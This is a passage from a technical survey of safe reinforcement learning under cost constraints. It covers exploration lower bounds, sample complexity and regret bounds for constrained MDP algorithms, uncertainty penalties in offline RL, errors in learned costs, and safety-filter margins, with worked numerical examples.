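A proof needs only two actions, A and B, and two possible worlds. In world 1, A is harmless and B causes a cost of 1 at every later step. In world 2, the roles are swapped. The agent has no observations before its first step, so it picks A with the same probability p in both worlds. It therefore picks the harmful action with probability 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, whatever the algorithm. With m actions of which only one is safe, the probability of picking a harmful action is at least 1 − 1/m in some world.

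If every run must be safe, knowing one safe action is not enough to learn the best one. Suppose the robot knows that always playing slow has a return of 6 and no cost, but has never tried fast. Fast might have a return of 10 and no cost, or it might cost 1 at every step. The robot can never risk trying fast, so if fast is harmless, it loses 4 units of return in every episode.

A budget on expected cost allows some experimentation. With γ = 0.9, no run can cost more than 10. If the budget is 1, the robot can play fast in a randomly chosen tenth of its episodes and stay within the budget in expectation, even in the worst case. With a budget of 0.1, it could do so in only one episode in a hundred. The gap between the budget and the known safe policy's expected cost thus limits how fast the agent can learn.

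Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) gave an early formulation of the problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Earlier exploration algorithms usually assumed that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Most physical systems violate this assumption because they would break before the agent had explored enough. Moldovan and Abbeel required the agent to remain able to return to where it started with at least a chosen probability, given its beliefs about the dynamics. They proved that finding the best exploration policy under this requirement is NP-hard, and proposed an efficient algorithm that searches only some of the safe policies.

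Later work on cost budgets usually assumes a known safe policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent can respect the budget in every episode with high probability if it knows a policy that costs strictly less than the budget. If it knows only that such a policy exists, they guarantee a limit on the total violation. Other papers assume a known safe action in every state, or costs that vary smoothly between similar states.

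### How many samples a near-optimal policy needs

Vaswani and colleagues studied learning in a simulator, where violations do no harm and only the final policy matters. The agent can ask the simulator for a random next state after any action in any state, and each answer counts as one sample. With S states and A actions, the number of samples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms, is as follows:

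- SA/((1−γ)³ε²) if the final policy may have a suboptimality and a violation of up to ε each
- SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) if the final policy may not exceed the budget at all.

An MDP without constraints also needs SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, so adding a constraint does not change the order of the sample count if small violations are acceptable. Ruling out all violations multiplies the count by 1/((1−γ)²ζ²). At γ = 0.9, this factor is 4 for a slack of ζ = 5 and 400 for ζ = 0.5. It falls to 1 only when the slack reaches its largest possible value, 10.

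The extra factor follows from a short calculation:

1. With N samples for each state-action pair, the estimated cost of a policy is wrong by about 1/√((1−γ)³N).
2. To be sure of meeting the budget, the algorithm plans with a slightly smaller one. The safety margin Δ must be at least as large as the error in the estimated cost.
3. By the earlier bound on budget sensitivity, this margin can lose up to Δ/((1−γ)ζ) in return. To keep the loss below ε, Δ can be at most ε(1−γ)ζ.
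4. The error must therefore be at most ε(1−γ)ζ, which requires N to be about 1/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.5, the agent must estimate costs to within 0.005 instead of 0.1. This 20-fold increase in accuracy requires 400 times the data. The designer doesn't need to know ζ in advance, because the agent can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) further samples.

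### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra samples

A robot that chooses between idling and working illustrates the lower bound. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the budget is 5. Idling has a return of 0 and a cost of 4.5, so the slack is 0.5. Working has a return of 10 and a cost of either 5 or 5.05. If the cost is 5, the robot should always work. If it is 5.05, the robot may work with probability at most 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, and its best return drops to 9.09.

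A robot that cannot tell the two cases apart must limit itself to working 91% of the time in both, so if the true cost is 5 it needlessly loses 0.91. This loss in return is 18 times the error of 0.05 in the cost. To get within ε of the best return, the robot must detect a difference in cost of about ε/20, which equals ε(1−γ)ζ. Detecting a difference x takes about 1/x² samples. If violations of 0.05 were acceptable, the robot could always work and would not need to tell the cases apart.

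Vaswani and colleagues prove their lower bound by hiding such a difference in the transition probabilities of a single state-action pair, so the algorithm must check about SA pairs to find it. The bound holds for discount factors close enough to 1 and small enough ε, and it matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

Outside a simulator, an agent must reach a state before it can sample from it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* extends both results to this online setting. For episodes of H steps, Liu and colleagues prove that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough if small constraint violations are allowed, and about SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) if none are. The simulator's lower bound also applies online, because any online learner can be run in a simulator. Online learning therefore needs no more data, in order of magnitude, than learning with a simulator.

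In these theorems, "no violation" describes only the policy that the algorithm returns. In the online version, that policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training. The mixture can meet the budget even if many of those policies exceed it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real robot will stay within the budget while it is learning.

### Regret with and without cancellation

Regret and total violation measure what happens during learning. In the signed versions, a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one, while strong regret and strong violation add up only the positive terms. A limit on strong violation therefore also limits the number of bad episodes. If strong violation never exceeds 100, the agent can violate the constraint by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes, however long it runs. A signed total of 100 allows any number of such episodes if enough cautious ones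 offset them.

If every policy meets the budget, none can earn more than OPT(b), and the two kinds of regret are equal. An algorithm that meets the budget in every episode therefore gets strong guarantees automatically, as long as the rewards don't change between episodes.

### Optimism for reward and pessimism for cost

After N trials of an action, the agent's estimate of its average reward or cost is typically wrong by about 1/√N. Ordinary exploration algorithms are optimistic and add a bonus of this size to the estimated reward. This makes rarely tried actions look attractive, and trying one either yields a high reward or corrects the estimate. Optimism about cost would be dangerous because the agent would assume that unfamiliar actions are safe.

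OptPess-LP, an algorithm from the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, raises its estimates of both reward and cost. The raised reward encourages exploration. The raised cost is, with high probability, at least as large as the true cost, so a policy that meets the budget under the raised cost also meets it under the true one. In each episode, the agent solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the budget.

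At first, the raised costs may be so high that no policy keeps them within the budget. The agent then runs its known safe policy π₀ until the raised cost of π₀ falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. After that, some mixtures of π₀ and less familiar policies also qualify, and the agent can explore further as its estimates improve.

This initial phase can be long. Let ζ₀ ≤ ζ be the slack of π₀. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of initial episodes is H⁴S³A divided by the smaller of ζ₀ and ζ₀². With 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and a slack of ζ₀ = 2, this is 12.5 million episodes. The bound covers the worst case, and an easy problem may need far fewer.

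Pessimism also complicates the regret proof. Such proofs normally rely on optimism to make the chosen policy look at least as good as the best one, but here the best policy may fail the pessimistic test. OptPess-LP compensates with a larger reward bonus, which contains a term proportional to 1/ζ₀. Its regret is of order (H³/ζ₀)√(S³AK), plus a term that hardly grows with K. With high probability, its violation is zero in every episode.

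### What a shrinking safety margin costs

Another way to be pessimistic is to train on a smaller budget, b − ε_k, in episode k, and to shrink the margin ε_k as the estimates improve. By the earlier argument for a fixed margin, a mixture that follows π₀ with probability ε_k/ζ₀ and the best policy otherwise respects the smaller budget and loses at most ε_k/((1−γ)ζ₀) of return. Over all episodes, the margin therefore costs at most

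Σ ε_k / ((1−γ)ζ₀)

A fixed margin therefore adds regret in proportion to K. If the margin is m/√k, the sum of 1/√k is at most 2√K, and the added regret is at most 2m√K/((1−γ)ζ₀). In the fast/slow example with a budget of 5, a margin of ε_k costs exactly 0.4ε_k. Three schedules that all start at a margin of 1 have very different totals:

| Margin in episode k | Return lost over 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|
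| 1 | 4,000 |
| 1/k^(1/6) | 1,034 |
| 1/√k | 79 |

The 2021 paper's other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses a margin of roughly 1/√k in episode k. The agent knows the cost that some safe policy achieves, but it doesn't know a safe policy. Over K episodes, its estimation errors and the margins each add up to about √K. The margins cancel the errors and keep the signed violation below a constant, however long the agent learns.

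That constant can be very large. For 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, a slack of 2 and 90% confidence, the prescribed margin falls below half the slack only after about 25 billion episodes. Until then, the proof does not rule out the agent violating the constraint in every episode.

### When the known safe policy has little slack

A designer's safe policy may have far less slack than the safest policy available. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) examines how much this difference matters. "Hard" means the expected cost must stay within the budget in every episode, though a single run can still exceed it by chance. "Adversarial" means the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

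They start from an existing algorithm, S-OPS, which chooses a promising policy and works out a pessimistic estimate w of its cost. If w exceeds the budget, S-OPS runs the safe policy instead with probability

q = (w − b) / (w − β)

where β is an upper bound on the safe policy's cost. This makes the expected cost at most b. With b = 5 and w = 8, the agent runs the safe policy in 37.5% of episodes if β = 0, but in 75% if β = 4.

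Rearranging the formula gives q(b − β) = (1 − q)(w − b), so with ζ₀ = b − β,

q = (1 − q)(w − b)/ζ₀

The factor 1 − q is the probability that the agent runs the uncertain policy. Each such run provides data that tends to lower w, and Zuo and Stradi prove that the sum of (1 − q)(w − b) over all episodes grows only as √K. The regret from falling back on the safe policy is therefore of order √K/ζ₀. The earlier analysis of S-OPS left out the factor 1 − q and obtained √K/ζ₀² for a slack below 1.

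The new algorithm, MA-OPS, first finds a better safe policy, with a slack of at least ζ/2, and then runs S-OPS from that policy. The search takes about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes and doesn't exceed the budget. The regret falls to about √K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ). With ζ₀ = 0.1, ζ = 5 and K = 1 million, it drops from 10,000 to 202, ignoring constants and other factors. A matching lower bound shows that no safe algorithm can improve how the regret depends on K, ζ₀ and ζ, except by logarithmic factors.

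The choice between idling and working shows where the term √K/ζ comes from. If the observed cost of each episode has random noise of about 1, the robot needs more than K episodes to detect an excess smaller than about 1/√K. To stay safe, it must idle often enough to allow for an excess of that size. This extra idling loses about 1/√K × 1/((1−γ)ζ) in each episode, or √K/((1−γ)ζ) in total. Over 10,000 episodes with ζ = 0.5, that is about 2,000 units of return.

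### Margins that cover every episode

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) bounds strong violation without a known safe policy. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, is a primal-dual method with a shrinking margin. It regularises the policy and the multiplier, which dampens the oscillations described earlier.

With a signed total, the margins only have to outweigh the errors in sum, whereas for strong violation the margin has to be at least as large as the error in every episode. If episode k has error e_k and margin ε_k, the agent violates the constraint by at most e_k − ε_k, or not at all if the margin is larger. FlexDOME's error includes the noise in the estimates, the delay in the policy updates and the bias from regularisation. The slowest-shrinking part decreases only like 1/k^(1/6), so the margin must shrink equally slowly.

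FlexDOME has a strong regret of order K^(5/6) because the sum of 1/k^(1/6) over K episodes is about 1.2 K^(5/6). Its strong violation grows at most logarithmically. Earlier primal-dual methods with guarantees for the final policy had strong regret and strong violation of order K^(0.93) or K^(6/7). Other methods achieve √K for both, but their guarantees cover only the average of their policies. If the designer fixes the margin, regularisation and step size to suit ε, FlexDOME's final policy also meets the budget exactly and is within ε of optimal after about 1/ε⁴ episodes.

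OptPess-LP has a strong regret of order √K over K episodes and no violation, because it starts from a known safe policy. Without such a policy, an agent incurs more regret and some early violations. FlexDOME's proof allows the agent to violate the constraints in every episode up to a threshold that grows at least with the ninth power of the horizon. For a horizon of 5 steps, that factor alone is about 2 million.

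Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, using five random seeds. FlexDOME's constraint violation stayed near zero, while that of two other primal-dual methods kept growing. With a fixed budget, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. But the experiments used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem prescribes, because the full margin would have been too conservative. The results therefore show that a small margin works well on these problems, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee.

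### Large state spaces and tasks without episodes

Bounds that grow with the number of states are of little use when that number is very large, as it is for a robot with a camera. Linear MDPs avoid this dependence because their rewards, costs and transition probabilities are assumed to be linear functions of d known features. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithm for linear MDPs that stays within the budget in every episode. Its regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ζ₀, regardless of the number of states.

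The linear programme in OptPess-LP would be too large here. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, builds a randomised policy from the estimated values of reward and safety, with a weight λ on safety. It uses bisection to find a small λ at which the pessimistic cost estimate still meets the budget. If even the largest permitted λ fails, the agent runs its known safe policy. This happens in at most about d³H⁴/ζ₀² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor.

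Kitamura and colleagues called it an open question whether an algorithm could avoid the factor 1/ζ₀. Zuo and Stradi's lower bound partly resolves it. A large slack elsewhere in the problem can replace a small ζ₀ in the main term, but the factor 1/ζ remains when the rewards change.

Some tasks, such as controlling a power grid, never restart, so the natural objective is the average reward per step. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because no reset returns the agent to a familiar state. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, assume only that some policy links all the states that matter in the long run. They prove that the duality gap is still zero and give an algorithm for linear MDPs with regret and signed violation of order T^(2/3) after T steps. The best earlier rate in this setting was T^(3/4).

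The algorithm divides the T steps into blocks of H steps and treats each block as an episode. This loses a bounded amount in each block, or about T/H in total. The multiplier changes only once per block, which adds about √(HT) to the loss. The two terms are equal when H = T^(1/3), at about T^(2/3) each. For a million steps, that means 10,000 blocks of 100 steps.

Yu and colleagues left open whether a √T rate is possible. A later method, the state augmentation with a Huber potential described above, reaches about that rate in average-reward problems.

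### Limits on the cost of each step

A cost budget for the whole episode lets a robot offset a dangerous step with several careful ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the expected cost of each action. An action is safe if its cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. Applying this definition backwards from the last step gives a finite-horizon version of the viability kernel.

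Their algorithm, SVAE, has no safe policy to start from. It keeps a list of actions that may still be safe and explores optimistically among them. The total excess over all steps, without cancellation, is at most of order H√(SAK), plus a term that hardly grows with K. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only like a power of log K. The regret, ignoring logarithms, is of order

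√(SAH × min{V, K·Var*}) + S√(AH³ × min{K, C}) + S²AH²

Var* is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy, and V is the variance the agent encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. C measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. The regret grows like √K in the worst case, but in a fixed problem where the rewards of safe policies aren't random, it also grows only like a power of log K.

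Safety limits can make learning easier. If a warehouse has one predictable route and one where random traffic causes delays, a robot would normally need many trips to learn which is better. If the busy route is clearly unsafe, the robot can rule it out quickly without estimating its average delay. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on both the variance and the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions.

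### The rates compared

The table gives the growth in K or T and leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. The method of Efroni and colleagues, which is optimistic about both reward and cost, is a baseline.

| Method | Setting | Prior knowledge | Regret | Violation | Dependence of regret on slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programme | episodes | none | √K | √K, strong | none |
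| OptPess-LP | episodes | safe policy | √K | none in any episode | 1/ζ₀ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | episodes | cost of some safe policy | √K | constant, signed | 1/ζ₀ |
| MA-OPS | episodes, changing rewards | safe policy | √K | none in any episode | 1/ζ, plus a fixed term 1/(ζ₀ζ) |
| OPSE-LCMDP | episodes, linear | safe policy | √K | none in any episode | 1/ζ₀ |
| FlexDOME | episodes | slack of some safe policy | K^(5/6), strong | nearly constant, strong | 1/ζ through the margin |
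| Yu and colleagues | average reward, linear | slack, and how much long-run values vary between states | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3), signed | 1/ζ |
| SVAE | limit at every step | none | √K at worst | √K at worst, strong | none |

The exponents matter in long runs because they determine how quickly average regret falls. Reducing average regret per episode tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes if total regret grows as √K, and a million times as many if it grows as K^(5/6). If total regret grows as T^(2/3), reducing average regret per step tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps.

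Only the two methods that allow the strong violation to grow like √K have regret that doesn't depend on the slack. They are also the only two that need no prior knowledge of a safe policy or its cost. They suit an agent that trains in a simulator, or one whose constraint violations waste a little energy. A robot that could injure someone needs a known safe policy, and the designer can shorten its training by giving that policy as much slack as possible.

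## Penalties for uncertainty and costs learned from data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log, such as a year of a warehouse robot's movements, and cannot try actions before its policy goes into use. It can build a model of the environment from the log and use it to plan, but the plan that scores best in the model may depend on the model's errors. Penalising uncertain actions limits this risk if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error.

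### The guarantee for a valid uncertainty penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved a loss bound for agents that plan in a learned model. Let P̂ be the model's transition probabilities and V̂_r(π) the return that policy π earns in the model. The proof first compares V̂_r(π) with the true return V_r(π). Suppose the agent follows π in the model for t steps and in the real environment from then on. At t = 0 this gives the true return, and as t grows it approaches the return in the model. Raising t by 1 replaces one real transition with a modelled one, which changes the return by γᵗ times the expected value of

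G(s,a) = γ × [ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ], summed over next states s′

where V(s′) is the true return of π from s′. Adding up the changes shows that V̂_r(π) − V_r(π) equals the discounted total of G that the agent meets in the model.

Now let u(s,a) be a penalty that is at least |G(s,a)| for every policy, and let U(π) be the discounted total of u under π in the model. The model's estimate of any return is then wrong by at most U(π). If π̂ maximises r − u in the model, then for every other policy π

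V_r(π̂) ≥ V̂_r(π̂) − U(π̂) ≥ V̂_r(π) − U(π) ≥ V_r(π) − 2U(π)

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalised score. The agent therefore loses at most 2U(π) compared with π.

Since π can be any policy, the agent's return is at least the highest value the bound gives for any choice of π. Suppose the policy that produced the log has a return of 7 and a total uncertainty of 0.2, while the best policy has a return of 9 and a total uncertainty of 1.5. Comparing the agent with the first policy guarantees a return of at least 6.6, and comparing it with the best policy guarantees at least 6. If more data halved the best policy's uncertainty to 0.75, the guarantee would rise to 7.5.

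A valid u can be large. A transition error of only 0.001 at γ = 0.99 can shift a return by about 10, by the earlier bound, so the possible loss of 2U(π) can reach about 20 out of a maximum return of 100.

### Why only the comparison policy needs coverage

The learned policy's uncertainty, U(π̂), does not appear in the final bound. An agent that maximises V̂_r without a penalty has a loss of up to U(π) + U(π̂), and the second term can be very large because the agent seeks high estimates, many of which are errors. With the penalty, the agent enters an uncertain region only if the modelled reward there outweighs the possible error. The log therefore has to cover one good policy well, but can omit most of what bad policies do.

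Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the problem to a "spurious correlation". The agent uses the same data to form its estimates and to choose its actions, so it tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high by luck. Suppose there is one state, and the log contains 100 uses of slow, with an average reward of 0.6, and a single use of each of 20 other actions, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one of the 20 gave 1 in the log is 99.9%. If one did, an agent that picks the action with the highest average earns a return of 3 at γ = 0.9, instead of 6. If the agent first subtracts 1/√N from the average of an action with N uses, slow scores 0.5 and the others score at most 0.

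Their algorithm applies this idea to MDPs with a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ from each estimated action value, where Γ is, with high probability, at least as large as the estimation error. When it is, the resulting estimate never exceeds the learned policy's true value. Along the optimal policy, each step lowers the estimate by at most 2Γ, one Γ for possible estimation error and one for the penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the expected total of Γ along the optimal policy.

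Yu and colleagues add up the uncertainty along the path that π takes in the model, whereas Jin and colleagues do so along the optimal policy's path in the real environment. In the second version, the log has good coverage if it visits every state-action pair at least a fixed fraction as often as the optimal policy does. The loss then shrinks like 1/√K for K logged runs, so four times as much data halves it. For linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can do better, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

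The same penalty can keep a policy within a cost budget if the agent adds it to the estimated cost. If a policy satisfies V̂_c(π) + U(π) ≤ b in the model, its real cost is also within the budget b. This test rejects some safe policies, but it accepts every policy with V_c(π) + 2U(π) ≤ b. An offline agent can therefore safely choose a good policy only if the data cover it well and its cost is far enough below the budget.

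### How an error in a learned cost spreads

The agent often has to learn the cost function too, from accident reports or human labels. Suppose that in the fast/slow example, the agent uses the log to estimate the cost of fast as 0.8 per step instead of 1, and correctly estimates the cost of slow as 0. At λ = 0.45, fast seems to earn 1 − 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.64 after the penalty, which beats 0.6 for slow, but its true penalised reward is only 0.55. The agent therefore switches from always slow to always fast, and the true cost rises from 0 to 10.

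The perturbation bound for wrong rewards still holds here, but it limits the loss in the true penalised score, not the cost. The error in the penalised reward is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 per step, so the true penalised score can fall by at most 0.9. It actually falls by 0.5, from 6 to 5.5, because the agent gains 4 units of return and incurs 10 units of cost, which nearly cancel once the cost is weighted by 0.45. A designer who cares about the cost itself therefore cannot rely on a small loss in the penalised score.

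The same error has a less abrupt effect under a budget. With b = 5, the learned cost of playing fast with probability p is 8p, so the agent plays fast 62.5% of the time. The true cost is 6.25, which exceeds the budget by 1.25. In general, if the learned cost is within ε of the true cost for every state and action, the learned total cost is within ε/(1−γ) of the true total, or within 2 in the example.

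Subtracting this worst case from the budget restores safety. With a budget of 3, the agent plays fast 37.5% of the time, for a true cost of 3.75 and a return of 7.5 instead of 8. A policy whose true cost is at most b − 2ε/(1−γ) always passes the stricter test, so the return lost is at most

OPT(b) − OPT(b − 2ε/(1−γ))

This is 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 in the example, about three times the actual loss of 0.5. The bound has to allow for a learned cost that is either too high or too low.

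Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors in predicted reward only reduce performance, while errors in predicted cost near the budget cause violations. They study sequence models, which learn to imitate logged runs given a label for the remaining budget. Few logged runs incur exactly the permitted cost, so the model has little data for the label it will receive in use. Their method discards the runs that exceeded the budget and relabels the rest as if each had started with the full budget. With a budget of 5, a run that cost 2 gets 3 added to each of its labels. The model then learns from runs well inside the budget, which creates an informal safety margin. The method met the constraints in 35 of 38 tasks.

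### Errors where the optimiser goes

The guarantees above require a bound on the error for every state and action that the relevant policies visit. Model training usually measures the average error on the log, which can be tiny even when the error on a rare action is large. If the action fast makes up only 1% of logged steps, its cost is wrong by 0.2 and the other costs are exact, the average error is 0.002. An agent that always plays fast has an average error of 0.2, which is 100 times larger. If a policy visits each state-action pair at most C times as often as the log does, its average error can be up to C times the logged average. No finite C exists when the policy uses an action missing from the log.

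Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether uncertainty penalties detect such errors. They first measured how well several penalties ranked a model's errors on data from other policies. Then they trained policies in the model without any penalty, selected those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their steps in the true simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, where 1 means a perfect ranking:

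| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

An ensemble is a group of models that differ only in their random initialisation or the order of their training data. On HalfCheetah, the better penalties ranked errors less well where the agent exploited those errors, but there was no such drop on Hopper. The last penalty came from work with much less data and was almost useless here, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another.

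### Uncertainty estimates that are too low

If the agent uses only a fraction k of a valid penalty, with k below 1, repeating the three-step proof gives

V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r(π) − (1+k) U(π) − (1−k) U(π̂)

At k = 0.5, the bound includes half of U(π̂), the learned policy's own uncertainty, so good coverage of π is no longer enough to guarantee a small loss. A penalty that is too large does less damage. For k above 1, the U(π̂) term disappears and the loss is at most (1+k)U(π), so excess caution raises the bound only in proportion to the uncertainty along the comparison policy.

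Practical methods rarely have a valid penalty. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, acknowledge that this penalty "lacks theoretical guarantees", and tune its weight. Their agent still scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of logged robot data. The exception was the Hopper dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs, where the penalised agent scored 23.7, the unpenalised one 56.0, and imitation of the log 111.9. A valid penalty would have kept the agent close to the imitating policy, unless that policy's uncertainty was also large. So the penalty was probably wrong or too coarse, or training failed to find the best penalised policy.

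*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains a walking robot in a learned model and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among five predictors. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (November 2026), Singh tested the released model on ten recorded episodes. Over 100 steps, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly understated their size. If errors were normally distributed and the disagreement had the right scale, 68% of them would lie within one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% did. For normal errors, that figure would mean the actual standard deviation was about 17 times the predicted one.

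Singh found several causes. The five predictors share most of their network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. At each step, the software also feeds all five the average of their predictions, which removes the differences that would otherwise grow along with the error. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%.

The designer can correct a constant shortfall by raising the penalty's weight, but one weight cannot correct a shortfall that depends on the length of the forecast. Singh therefore fitted a separate scale for each forecast length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This restored the expected 68% of errors within one standard deviation, but fewer than the expected 95% fell within two, so the largest errors remained more common than the penalty implied. The study covers one robot and one gait. Singh trained no policy, so the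 effect on return is unknown.

Another remedy sets the scale from held-out data. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides the disagreement among value estimates by a high quantile of the prediction errors on that data. Without this division, the score on one Hopper task fell from 59.3 to 16.1. The ablation used one random seed, and its score of 59.3 is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, which give an average of 101.6 on the same task over three seeds, including that one.

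In the same ablation, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score slightly on a Walker2d task, from 82.5 to 77.4, and severely on the Hopper task, from 58.1 to 13.7. Upadhyay concludes that the weight must suit the task, and chooses it with held-out data. Dividing penalties by one global quantile makes them comparable between tasks, but gives no guarantee for any particular state.

Calibration also needs data that cover the policy being evaluated. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects estimates of a policy's return and groups the results by effective sample size, a measure of how much of the logged data is relevant to that policy. Calibration reduced the error by 80.8% in the group with the most relevant data and by 74.7% in the middle group. It increased the error by 16.8% in the group with the least relevant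 data, where an offline agent most needs a reliable estimate.

### Long-run costs that look too low

When an agent minimises over learned costs, even unbiased noise makes the minimum too low on average. Suppose two actions both have a true long-run cost of 5, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The smaller estimate is 4 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4, so it averages 4.5. With ten actions, the average falls to almost 4.

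Learning algorithms feed these minima back into earlier estimates. If the minimum is 0.5 too low at every step and γ = 0.9, the bias adds up to 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. A policy that costs 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, then appears to cost only 0.5. Accurate cost data for every step does not prevent this, because the error arises when the algorithm combines the steps.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* checked two standard algorithms for this effect, one that uses trust regions and one that adjusts a multiplier. It compared their cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both consistently underestimated the cost during training. The multiplier also depends on measured cost, so biased estimates can affect a method even when its update rule is sound.

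The paper's remedy, MICE, stores states where the agent incurred a cost and adds an artificial cost to similar states. It raises this extra cost when estimates are too low and reduces it when they are too high. On the tested tasks, the bias moved close to zero and violations fell. Replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. A uniform increase raises the apparent cost of safe and unsafe states alike, giving the agent little reason to prefer the safe ones.

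An offline agent cannot run new episodes to check its estimates. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a loss function that penalises underestimates of cost more than overestimates. If half the logged actions in a state lead to a cost of 0 and half to a cost of 10, an ordinary squared loss gives an estimate of 5. Weighting underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3 gives 7. The agent first learns to reduce cost, then fine-tunes the same policy for reward, with a multiplier that keeps the fine-tuning from undoing the cost reduction. The asymmetric loss makes the estimate more cautious, but its weights do not depend on how much data the log contains for each state, so the margin can be too small in rare states and needlessly large in common ones.

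### Margins that leave no feasible policy

A margin large enough to cover every error may rule out every policy. In the previous section's example, the robot's safest option, idling, costs 4.5 against a budget of 5. If the learned cost may be off by 2 in total, the safe budget is 3, and no policy meets it. The designer must then collect better data, relax the real budget or keep the robot switched off.

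Thomas and colleagues use calibrated set-valued models, which predict a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set, so it never overestimates an action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a sufficient penalty for failure, their theorem guarantees that the agent's choice is safe in any state where some action has a worst-case value of at least 0. Far from the data, there may be no such action, because the sets must be large to remain calibrated.

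In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the worst case, which they found too conservative. An average can hide a prediction of failure. Suppose four of five models predict that an action leads to a state worth 6, and the fifth predicts a failure worth −18.7. The average is about 1.1, so the agent prefers this action to a safe one that is certain to be worth 1. Using the worst case, it would choose the safe action. The theorem explains the method's design but doesn't cover the agents they tested.

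In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) calculate exactly how much margin a learned safety filter needs. A control barrier function B is at most 0 in safe states, and in every state some action leads to a next state where B is at most β times its current value, for some β below 1. If an error pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, β is the share of the excursion that can remain one step later. The filter gives each state-action pair a learned score and blocks actions whose score is too high.

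Let the learned score be wrong by at most ε, and suppose the excursion is currently at most m. To be sure of allowing at least one action, the filter must accept scores up to m + ε. An accepted action then has a true score of at most m + 2ε, and the next excursion is at most β(m + 2ε). The excursion stays within m if m = β(m + 2ε), which gives

m = 2βε/(1−β)

The designer must tighten the original constraint by this amount. If the filter learns from an expert controller instead of a known barrier function, the required margin is 2ε/(1−β). For ε = 0.1 metres, the margins are as follows:

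| β | Known barrier function | Learned from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.9 | 1.8 m | 2 m |
| 0.99 | 19.8 m | 20 m |

If a robot may move up to 1 metre either side of the centre of an aisle, the margins in every row but the first leave the tightened aisle empty. He and colleagues warn of this and recommend keeping β well below 1. They also train a version of the filter by reinforcement learning, but give no safety guarantee for it because they have no bound on its error.

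### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

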